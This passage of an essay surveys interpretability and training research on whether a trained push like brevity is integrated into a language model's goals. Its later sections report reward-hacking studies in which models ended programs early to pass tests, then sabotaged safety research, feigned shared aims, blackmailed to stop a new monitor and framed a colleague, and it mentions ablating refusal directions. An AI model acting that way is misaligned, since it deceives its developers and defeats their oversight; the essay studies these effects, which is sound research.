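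Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the calibrated level. Weak steering hardly changed the answers, and strong steering made them repetitive or incoherent. An investigator who tried only one high setting might see no recovery and wrongly conclude that nothing in the model counteracted the steering.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how sensitive this kind of test is. The topics were useless for answering the questions, so the pushes toward them were known not to be integrated. Even so, the most resistant model visibly resisted in only 7.4% of trials. The real rate may be higher, because some answers probably never went off course and silent recoveries didn't count. But the smaller models almost never resisted, and that is no reason to think unrelated topics were better integrated into them. A lack of resistance is therefore weak evidence about whether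 a push is integrated.

### Noticing the error and staying on course

The model might have restarted because some part of it detected the steering itself, or only because the text it had written so far was off topic. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers in a fresh conversation as the beginning of the model's own reply, then let the model continue without steering.

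The unsteered model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of these trials, depending on the length of the text, compared with only 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. This may overstate the gap, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. But the off-topic text was clearly enough to trigger a restart without anything monitoring the activations. Steering mainly made the correction harder. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

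This matters for a push like brevity, whose effects are harder to notice than text about body positions in an answer about probability. An answer that skips the seventh of eleven steps may still read well, so even a model with a strong objective to be thorough might not start again.

After a restart, the steering continues, and the model still has to stay on the subject. It may do so only because its latest words are on the subject and it tends to continue in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes of recovery by scoring the relevance of steered text in three conditions. The text scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage that the model had written without steering, and 54.5 after the steered model's own corrections.

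The relevant passage therefore raised the score by 21.8 points, while a natural correction was associated with a rise of 45.8 points. The researchers conclude that recent relevant text explains roughly half of the improvement. They suggest that the rest may occur because the model's own wording is more useful context than a general passage, because correcting itself engages other internal mechanisms, or because the model uses the steering as information about what to suppress.

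Selection could also explain part of the gap. The researchers count a recovery only if the new attempt scores better than the old one, so the natural corrections had all succeeded already. The steered continuations in the other two conditions weren't filtered this way. A fairer comparison would include all the restarts, whether or not they helped.

### Removing what limits the push

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to recovery. They paired each question with its own answer and then with the answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of trials, and successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same, so the ablation seems to have affected whether the model tried again rather than how well it began. Removing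 random features with similar activity had no such effect.

The features don't act uniformly as an error detector. About half were more active when the answer was off topic, and most of the others showed little difference or the opposite pattern. The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions and found that recoveries fell when they removed either the features more active off topic or the rest. They describe the reductions here as 30% to 45%, but removing all 26 features lowered successful recoveries only from 5.0% to 3.8%, or by about 24%. With about 240 trials in each condition, that is a difference of about three recoveries, which is too few to show much.

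The design is still useful because it removes whatever opposes the push rather than the push itself. An investigator could similarly look for features in the brief assistant that become active when a short answer leaves something out, and then remove them. If the assistant then skipped steps it had previously included, those features had been limiting its brevity. This would be direct evidence about arbitration, which both the authority criterion and the service criterion require.

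A prompt had a much larger effect than the ablation. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of trials and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the prompt, so it made them more frequent but not more effective. The prompt may have strengthened some existing way of checking answers, or it may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely.

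Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models. After the researchers trained it on examples of self-correction, it started over more often, but its corrections were no more successful. They tried only one training method, without steering. Still, a model can evidently learn to announce a correction without getting better at making one, so an investigator should score what follows the announcement.

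The biggest gap between this experiment and the question of integration is that the experimenters imposed the push. They chose features the model had learned and held them at a high strength, but the rest of the model had never trained with a body-positions feature that was always on. When a push arises in training, the other parts of the network adjust as it grows. They may come to rely on it or stop counteracting it, and in either case the model would resist it less.

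### Wrappers

Companies usually turn a general language model into an assistant by fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. A habit of giving short answers could easily arise at this stage, but the model might keep its earlier ability to write long ones.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found something like this in small models. They trained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly a, and then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that usually or always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get those right by counting a's, as before, and adding one.

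After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost its ability to count a's. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the ability came back, and the model became worse at its new task. A simple classifier could also still read the number of a's from the model's activations. The researchers call the small addition made by fine-tuning a wrapper. The clearest results came from fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which changes the parameters only slightly at each step. In one condition, a higher rate did more lasting damage to the original ability.

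The next task was more realistic and used models that wrote children's stories. After these models were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, their activations still carried information about twists, and brief retraining brought the twists back.

If the assistant's brevity were a wrapper, an investigator might be able to restore full answers by removing a few neurons, with everything else intact. We would expect this result if brevity were dominant but not integrated. But Jain and colleagues studied abilities rather than aims, and a part can be small and easy to remove while still serving the whole. A boiler runs without its thermostat, for example, but the thermostat still serves the people in the house. The researchers warn that further fine-tuning could accidentally remove a wrapper that makes a model safe. A model's caution might be thin in this way and still do what its other goals require.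 So a component that is easy to remove may or may not be integrated.

Later work suggests that wrappers are only one possible result of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined how models keep track of the things a text mentions and found that fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms the models already had. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists both results in its review of earlier research, along with cases in which fine-tuning bypassed an ability without deleting it.

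*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that training on example answers mostly changes style and leaves meaning alone. Length is largely a matter of style, so a thin version of brevity is quite plausible. But *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) still treats whether training brings out old abilities or teaches new ones as a question for experiments.

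Refusal of harmful requests is the closest real example of a trained tendency that researchers have both strengthened and removed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes studies that found refusal directions in several models and showed that amplifying or ablating these directions changed how often the models refused. The survey treats this result as evidence of a separable mechanism in those models, but calls the wider depth of safety integration "an open measurement question".

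### Silent repair

If an investigator removes the brevity component and everything else works as before, nothing seems to have depended on it. But other parts of the network may have made up for the loss without any visible sign.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and all the later layers have reacted. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever relies on it and so make the total effect at least as large.

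When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of what was lost. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout doesn't explain the compensation.

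*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing with single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. It measures repair by comparing what a head directly adds to the output with what is lost when the head is removed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one text to another. Sometimes the rest of the network made up more than the head had contributed, and the model did better without it.

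Some of this repair is rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining components contribute more to the logits. For example, if a head supplies 0.5 of the right token's logit of 10, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%, the logit falls by only 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

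Repair can therefore mislead an investigator in two ways. First, quick factual answers might have depended on brevity but survive its removal because something else compensated, which would make an integrated subobjective look merely dominant. Second, the assistant might keep giving short answers after the ablation, either because other parts share the aim of brevity, which would suggest integration, or because of rescaling, which has nothing to do with aims.

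McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect, because later layers can compensate. The investigator can compare what those layers contribute before and after the ablation, then also remove the parts that compensated. Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing the original component alone should still have some effect.

### Wrong names and shared machinery

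These tests also assume that the component's label is accurate. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online post, objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A commenter on the post suggested ignoring activations below about half of the maximum.

McKenzie and colleagues linked 26 features to self-correction, but they regard the features' labels, which language models wrote, as unreliable. The feature with the second-strongest tie to off-topic text was labelled as relating to acknowledgments sections in academic writing. A feature labelled "concise answers" could just as easily respond to the end of a message. Before relying on the label, an investigator should strengthen the feature across many kinds of request and see whether anything besides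 the length of the answers changes.

Even when an intervention targets the right component, the damage that follows may come from the method. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering models back towards honesty when their instructions told them to deceive. One added the same push to every token, and the other two changed only tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, all three raised honesty scores to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, but the uniform push harmed the models' general abilities most. Someone who tried only the uniform push might have concluded that those abilities conflicted with honesty. Comparing several methods, along with random changes of the same size, makes this mistake less likely.

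The hardest problem is that two functions can depend on the same component without sharing an aim. The brevity component might also help the model tell when any piece of text is complete. Removing it could then cause rambling answers to quick questions, unfinished code and letters that never reach a signature. Brevity would look deeply integrated by the simple test, even though the code and letters depended on the general ability to tell when text is complete rather than on the aim of keeping answers short.

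An investigator could separate the two by removing the component and then restoring the short answers another way, such as with a word limit in the prompt. If quick factual answers become accurate again, their accuracy depended on their being short, as the service criterion requires. If they stay inaccurate at the right length, they probably depended on something else the component did. The code and the letters are a further check, because a general word limit shouldn't repair them. The test only works if the model can still follow a word limit without the component, which the length of its answers will show.

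## What the system says about the objective that wins

Language models sometimes comment on their own behaviour unprompted. If a model objects to what it has just done, this may be a sign that the dominant subobjective isn't integrated into its other goals.

### The model that kept writing 48

Anthropic reported a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its working led to the equation −½S = −12, so the area S was 24, but it wrote 48. It flagged the discrepancy, checked the multiplication and confirmed 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer.

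This went on for some time. The model wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, stated that the answer was 24, and then gave 48 again. It suggested that a demon had possessed it, and later that its fingers were possessed. At one point it proposed accepting 48 and moving on. It finally multiplied both sides of the equation by −2, correctly got 24, and put 48 in the box for the final answer.

The cause was probably the label Anthropic used to assign rewards for this problem in training. The label was wrong, so the model received more reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and had seen similar behaviour in the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

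Anthropic traced the 48 with an attribution graph, which links an output to the features that contributed to it. The graph led to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to a token from the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48. The push towards 48 therefore seems to have started before the model did any arithmetic.

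The push toward 48 looks dominant but not integrated into the model's goals. The answer was meant to give the triangle's area, and the push persisted after the model had calculated that the area wasn't 48. Its output also described 48 as a mistake, much as the unwilling addict rejects his craving.

But one transcript can't show that such a push usually wins. Anthropic later estimated that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, though it occasionally gave up and returned, say, an empty list. So a model could write the unwanted response several times in a row and still give the right final answer. Whether the push counts as dominant depends on whether an investigator scores each attempt or only the final answer.

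These estimates also leave out conflicts that never became visible. If a model recited 48 without calculating the area, or adjusted its working to reach 48, the transcript would contain an ordinary wrong answer. That answer would earn the same reward under the faulty label, so further training could end the thrashing while the model kept answering 48.

### Whether a memorised answer is an objective

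The push towards 48 may be too slight to count as an objective. It concerned one number in one problem, and nothing in the transcript suggests that the model made plans to reach it. Someone who keeps writing last year's date in January isn't aiming to do so. Mythos Preview's thrashing over variable names in code strengthens this objection. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not just memorised answers.

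It makes sense to ask whether a push serves the rest of the system even when the push is very simple. The simplicity also helps, because here we know which answer was right, what the model's reasoning supported and how the rival answer probably arose. Investigators will rarely know as much about a habit like brevity. The push also survived many corrections, so it was more than a single slip.

Language models tend to repeat what is already in the text, so part of that persistence may have arisen because each 48 made another more likely. To test this, an investigator could delete the earlier 48s and let the model continue from its correct working. They could also ask for a third of the area, which is 8. A model that had memorised a false value for the area should tend to answer 16, while one with a tendency to produce the number 48 itself should still tend to answer 48. Anthropic doesn't report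 trying either test.

The conflict might also have been between two pieces of evidence about the answer, rather than between two aims. A student who works out 24 but remembers that the textbook gives 48 still has only one aim, to get the right answer. This explanation fits the start of the transcript, where the model questions its result and checks it. It fits the later part less well, where the model concludes that the answer is 24, writes this down, and then writes 48 anyway. By then the memorised answer was affecting what the model wrote without changing its conclusion.

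The case is therefore reasonable evidence that training can create a push that controls a model's output contrary to the model's own reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that an aim the model pursues by planning could do the same.

### Whether the distress is only a manner of speaking

Opus 4.6 learned to write from human text, and people also type in capitals and joke about demons when they are frustrated. Its complaints could just follow the way people usually write a character who keeps making the same mistake.

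When Anthropic looked inside the model, it found that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing, and that a feature for self-deprecating admissions of error was active in many of them. But the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was relevantly active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. It therefore responds to more than distressed words, but it isn't specific to conflicting objectives. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing, and also when the model tried to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I, where it was stuck but had no competing answer.

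Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic warns that these representations can apply to any character in a text, including fictional ones. A model writing a story about a frustrated typist might well show the same pattern. Anthropic doesn't treat the representations as evidence for or against real experience.

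A better answer to the objection is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the model's distress. Without the capitals and the demon, the model would still have worked out 24, called 48 a mistake and written 48, and anyone can check both answers against the arithmetic. Its explanation, involving a demon and possessed fingers, is plainly false, but an investigator can reject that explanation and still accept the model's report that something went wrong.

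Opus 4.6 also commented on thrashing later, when Anthropic interviewed three instances of it before release. One said that the model's own computation was being "overridden by something external to its reasoning", and that this would be a candidate for a genuinely bad experience. That instance was discussing thrashing as a phenomenon rather than remembering an episode, and Anthropic had shown some of the instances drafts of its report on the model. The instance also assumed that the reasoning was the model's own and the push was not, which needs an argument because both were in the same network. Its comment clearly states something like the authority criterion but adds no evidence that the criterion is right.

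### Words put in the model's mouth

A model can notice that it keeps writing 48 without access to its own workings, because the number is in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions for introspection. A model's report about an internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state. Someone could stimulate a model so that it finishes "I am thinking about" with "love", but this wouldn't show that it had recognised a thought about love. Lindsey accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

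One experiment by Lindsey tests whether models can tell what they meant to say. He showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread" (a prefill). When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange but planted the concept of bread in the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. To represent the concept, he took the model's activations when asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. With the concept planted, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one example, the reason was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

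Lindsey measured the effect on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control for interference in general, he planted an unrelated word. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted concept had overwritten it. Planting the right word after the forced reply, during the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey concludes that some models decide whether they meant an output partly by consulting their own earlier activations.

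G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They paired open requests (think of a food) with specific ones (describe haggis). The model tends to settle on a topic for an open request before it writes its first word. They asked it to answer and then to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the model's stored results from reading the user's message with those from the paired request.

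Swapping the stored results could change the report in either direction. When the model had chosen a food freely and the researchers swapped in results that pointed to haggis, it wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight pairs of requests, although in some it depended on when they made the swap. When they forced the model to begin with haggis and swapped in matching results, it stopped reporting the prefill. In the five topics where it had reliably reported short prefills, the probability of a report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that it compares the answer with its earlier intention only when it is about to report.

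In these experiments, "I meant to say that" seems to mean that the output matches something that was active earlier. This is a problem for using such reports to test integration, because a push that is dominant but not integrated can also be active earlier. Suppose training has given the brief assistant a strong push towards short answers, which becomes active as soon as it reads a request. We would then expect the assistant to say that it meant to be brief and to offer a plausible reason, whether or not brevity serves any of its other goals. Lindsey's planted concept was a push with no connection to the model's goals, and the model still said it had meant to produce the output.

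Thrashing doesn't quite fit this account. The "say 48" feature was active before the answer, so 48 should have passed a check of this kind, but the model rejected it as a mistake. Perhaps the model relied on the arithmetic, which gave it a clear standard for mistakes. The right length of an answer seldom has such a clear standard.

Models can also respond to their own text without reporting anything. G. and Lindsey found that models trained as assistants predict the next word more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference depends partly on an internal representation of how surprising the text is. The researchers split the effect of their swap into a part along the representations of surprise and uncertainty, and a remainder. The first part didn't change the model's report, while the remainder changed it as much as the whole swap had.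 What a model says about its output and how it processes that output can therefore depend on different mechanisms, so they need separate tests.

### What a model can fail to notice

A model's failure to report a push is even weaker evidence. In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they detected one. Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, though it essentially never reported a concept when he hadn't planted one. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. If an investigator asks the brief assistant a vague question about its motives, it will probably miss most of them.

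Researchers also disagree about what successful detection shows. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could tell that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the interference accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or just detect and report irregularities.

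If the same is true of pushes that arise in training, a system's report that something seems wrong with an answer deserves more trust than its report that a habit of brevity caused the problem. These doubts apply less to the prefill experiments, where the planted concept had to match the forced word.

### Audits for conflict and inauthenticity

A developer can also search many conversations for signs that a system is divided, rather than asking it about a single impulse. Anthropic's automated audits include two relevant measures. "Internal conflict" covers evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. "Expressed inauthenticity" covers cases where a model distinguishes its authentic values from ones it treats as imposed through training.

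Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4.5, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to conduct about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6 and score the transcripts. On average, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on internal conflict and about the same on expressed inauthenticity. For Mythos Preview, a similar version of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself each pursued 1,150 starting instructions and scored the results. Mythos Preview scored lower than Opus 4.6 on both measures.

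Neither measure directly tests whether an objective is merely dominant. A model with conflicting beliefs about a date could score on internal conflict even if its aims agree. Averages can also hide rare but severe conflicts. Even if the audits resembled training, and thrashing occurred in one transcript in 10,000, we would expect only about 0.2 cases in 2,300 investigations. Because Mythos Preview scores itself, it may also overlook its own habits.

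A low score for inauthenticity is especially ambiguous. The model's values may fit together, the model may have learned not to draw the distinction in conversation, or the score could reflect capture.

The transcripts behind the scores can be more informative. Opus 4.6 regularly distinguished its core values from external guardrails, and it once described a "deep, trained pull toward accommodation" in itself. That description is close to a claim that accommodation is dominant but not integrated. An investigator could test this by finding a direction for accommodation, changing its strength and checking whether the model's other goals limit accommodation. Without such a test, the investigator can't rule out that the remark only repeats what people commonly say about chat assistants.

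### When training supplies the answer

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's statements about its values may come from that training rather than from inspecting those values. Some of this training may also be needed for a model to report on itself at all. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected planted concepts best when they took on the assistant persona they had acquired after their initial training. Lindsey likewise found that models with only the initial training had no net ability to detect them.

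A model's endorsement of its values doesn't establish that they are integrated into its goals. When Eleos AI Research interviewed Mythos Preview, the model described its values as authentically its own. Eleos also found that the model's reported beliefs closely matched a section of Anthropic's constitution, a document used in training that describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. The values may well be integrated, but a model that had learned only to describe them in the approved way would give the same answers.

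A model's doubts about its self-reports can also come from training. In 83% of Anthropic's automated interviews, Mythos Preview raised the concern that its reports were unreliable because they came from training. When Anthropic traced the model's expressions of uncertainty about its experience to the training data, it often found material on that subject. The model's caution may be justified, but it isn't independent confirmation that the reports are unreliable.

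Consistency makes a system's reports about itself somewhat more credible. Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers to questions about its circumstances with the same few words. Mythos Preview's answers were much less formulaic, and leading interviewers swayed it less than they swayed earlier models. Its descriptions of its circumstances also tended to agree with its internal representations of emotion. Anthropic therefore has slightly more confidence in Mythos Preview's reports, but still considers their reliability highly uncertain. Eleos found that, among harmless tasks, the preferences Mythos Preview reported only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. For instance, it reported preferring creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

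The problem persists in later models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, though he says nobody yet knows exactly what happened. Anthropic describes the later Claude Opus 5 as having a stable and mildly positive view of its circumstances. But Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%, then gave estimates between 15% and 35% after seeing internal documents and a draft of Anthropic's report on it. The documents may have given it good reasons to change its mind. Either way, an investigator who asks a model about itself needs to record what the model has already read.

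How much a statement shows depends on how often the model would make it if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that training has taught the brief assistant to speak well of its habits, so that it approves of 95% of the integrated ones and 90% of the merely dominant ones. If brevity was equally likely to be integrated or merely dominant, approval raises the chance that it is integrated only from 50% to 51%, while disapproval raises the chance that it is merely dominant to 67%. Disapproval is more informative here because it goes against the training. If training had instead taught the assistant to apologise for nearly everything, approval would be more informative. Prefills may be a case of this second kind, since Lindsey notes that developers train models to resist people who use prefills to get around refusals.

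An investigator could adapt Lindsey's experiment to test whether the assistant's approval of its push towards brevity is independent of that push. They would pick a request that the assistant normally answers with all eleven steps, force a reply with only four, and ask the assistant whether it meant to leave the others out. They would then repeat this while strengthening the push as the assistant reads the request. If the assistant approves of the short answer only when the push is stronger, its approval isn't independent.

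If the assistant disowns an answer by saying it didn't mean to leave out the seven steps, and then adds them, its other goals can still correct its brevity, at least once the omission has come up. If it apologises and leaves them out again, its case is much like that of Opus 4.6 with its triangle.

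## Training tests: does the objective spread, and can it be separated?

A developer who can retrain the brief assistant can add an objective and see what else changes. If the objective is integrated with the rest of the system, adding it should change other behaviour, and removing it without changing anything else should be hard. If it is a separate habit, the developer should be able to add or remove it without affecting other behaviour.

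Researchers have run many experiments of this kind since 2025, mostly to learn why a small amount of bad training can make a model dangerous. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about integration.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces worse behaviour in settings that the training didn't cover. Experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues). Later experiments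 produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports.

The usual test asks the trained model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and has another language model judge the answers. A high rate of bad answers shows that the new objective is connected to other behaviour, but not the direction of the connection. Training may have added the objective to the system's existing goals, or it may have changed those goals to fit the objective. Under the service criterion, only the first would count as integration, and the second is closer to capture.

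### Cheating with permission and without

The most relevant experiments concern reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. A coding model can do this by ending its program before any test runs, so that no test fails. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on some of the company's own coding environments where such tricks worked. The models had learned about the tricks from hints in their prompts or from documents written to teach them. Those that began cheating went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

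The researchers then changed how the prompt described cheating. When they told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the comparison with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail and a cheating one could pass. They trained one group of models with hints about how to cheat, and a second with the same hints plus a statement that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They trained a third group on a repaired version of the problems, where cheating was impossible. Each group had five training runs.

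The misalignment measure was an average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that drew each model into difficult situations. Another was how often the model tried to stop a new monitoring system, for instance by blackmail. The last was how often it framed a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role. The inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat, and models that cheated without permission scored clearly higher than those that never learned.

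This comes close to holding dominance fixed while changing how an objective relates to everything else. The first two groups face the same problems and earn the same rewards for the same tricks, and they differ only in whether the model has permission to cheat. Cheating without permission defeats the purpose of the task, but a model that has permission can cheat and still be doing what the developer wants.

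The result also complicates the idea that an integrated objective should spread. Permitted cheating does better on the service criterion because it serves the stated purpose of the exercise, yet it changes less of the model's other behaviour. An objective that already fits may require no other changes. An investigator therefore needs to know which other behaviour changed and whether it changed to accommodate the objective.

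### Where the match breaks down

A subobjective's dominance is visible only when it conflicts with the model's other goals, and permission to cheat removes most of that conflict. A model that cheats because its prompt invites it to may not have overridden any other goal, so equal rates of cheating don't necessarily mean equal dominance.

Two pushes toward a behavior can also produce it at equal rates but differ greatly in how much opposition they could overcome. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, for example, the models that learned to cheat without inoculation ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, so their cheating rates might not reveal such a difference.

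The prompts create another problem because researchers include permission to cheat in training but omit it when they test for misalignment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with an added sentence and exploited a loophole almost every time, but they almost never did so without the sentence. If cheating is no longer dominant in ordinary conversation, a lack of wider misalignment there is weak evidence of what dominant cheating would do.

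That sudden drop has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to cheat only when cheating is welcome, much as an integrated subobjective stops when it no longer serves a purpose. Or it may have learned to cheat whenever it sees a familiar string of words, regardless of their meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tests the second explanation by training models with fixed prompts unrelated to the bad behaviour, such as a made-up identity. In several set-ups, training with an irrelevant prompt also reduced the behaviour once the prompt was removed. In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and varying the wording of the inoculation prompt across examples eliminated its benefit.

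Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the effect, at least in some cases, comes from the mismatch between training and testing. They can't say how large a part, and each result comes from a single training run. Dubiński and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the models respond to the meaning of the permission. After inoculation in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic used the method.

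### Approval without protection

Jose and Stastny also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on a permission that disappears. They first fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. They then put it through the same training that rewarded cheating in the uninoculated models.

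Both groups reached a cheating rate of about 100%. But the models that had read the documents became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. The group that learned to cheat sooner didn't keep getting more training in cheating, because in this training method the model stops learning once all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward.

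This is better evidence that equally frequent cheating can have different effects on the rest of a model, but it isn't a clean comparison of integrated and merely dominant cheating. The documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned, mainly on the monitoring test. Still, the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

The result also bears on endorsement, because the model's explanation of how cheating could fit with good behaviour did nothing to contain the effects. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the model's statements about cheating while strengthening an older association between cheating and bad character. If the brief assistant had learned from similar documents that brevity is considerate, it might sincerely praise its short answers even while brevity damaged its other work.

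### Replications that disagree

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted an earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models cheated consistently, but their misalignment was inconsistent. Among the most misaligned models told about the tricks in their prompts, the average misalignment rate was only about 4% to 6%, and most of that came from one or two tests.

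They also compared different framings of the cheating, with one run for each. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) prints framings with the same names. These range from a request to cheat whenever possible, because this will help the developers understand their environments, to a warning that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would ever use such egregious hacks. Golechha and colleagues' smallest model learned to cheat under every framing, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. But on the two tests that showed much misalignment, the inoculating prompts produced the most, the reverse of Anthropic's result.

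Golechha and colleagues acknowledged that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The runs also included a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, and they later found signs that removing it would allow more misalignment. So their experiment doesn't refute the inoculation result, but it shows that cheating can become dominant without reliably changing the rest of a model. Whether it spreads seems to depend on the model, the details of training, and the framing.

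### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained to give bad medical advice can learn a narrow solution, in which it gives bad advice about medicine and otherwise behaves as before. It can also learn a general solution, in which it becomes harmful across many subjects and bad medical advice is one result. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, because all the examples are about medicine.

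Training often finds the general solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. For the brief assistant, the narrow solution might be to shorten only recipes, while the general one might be to put less effort into every answer.

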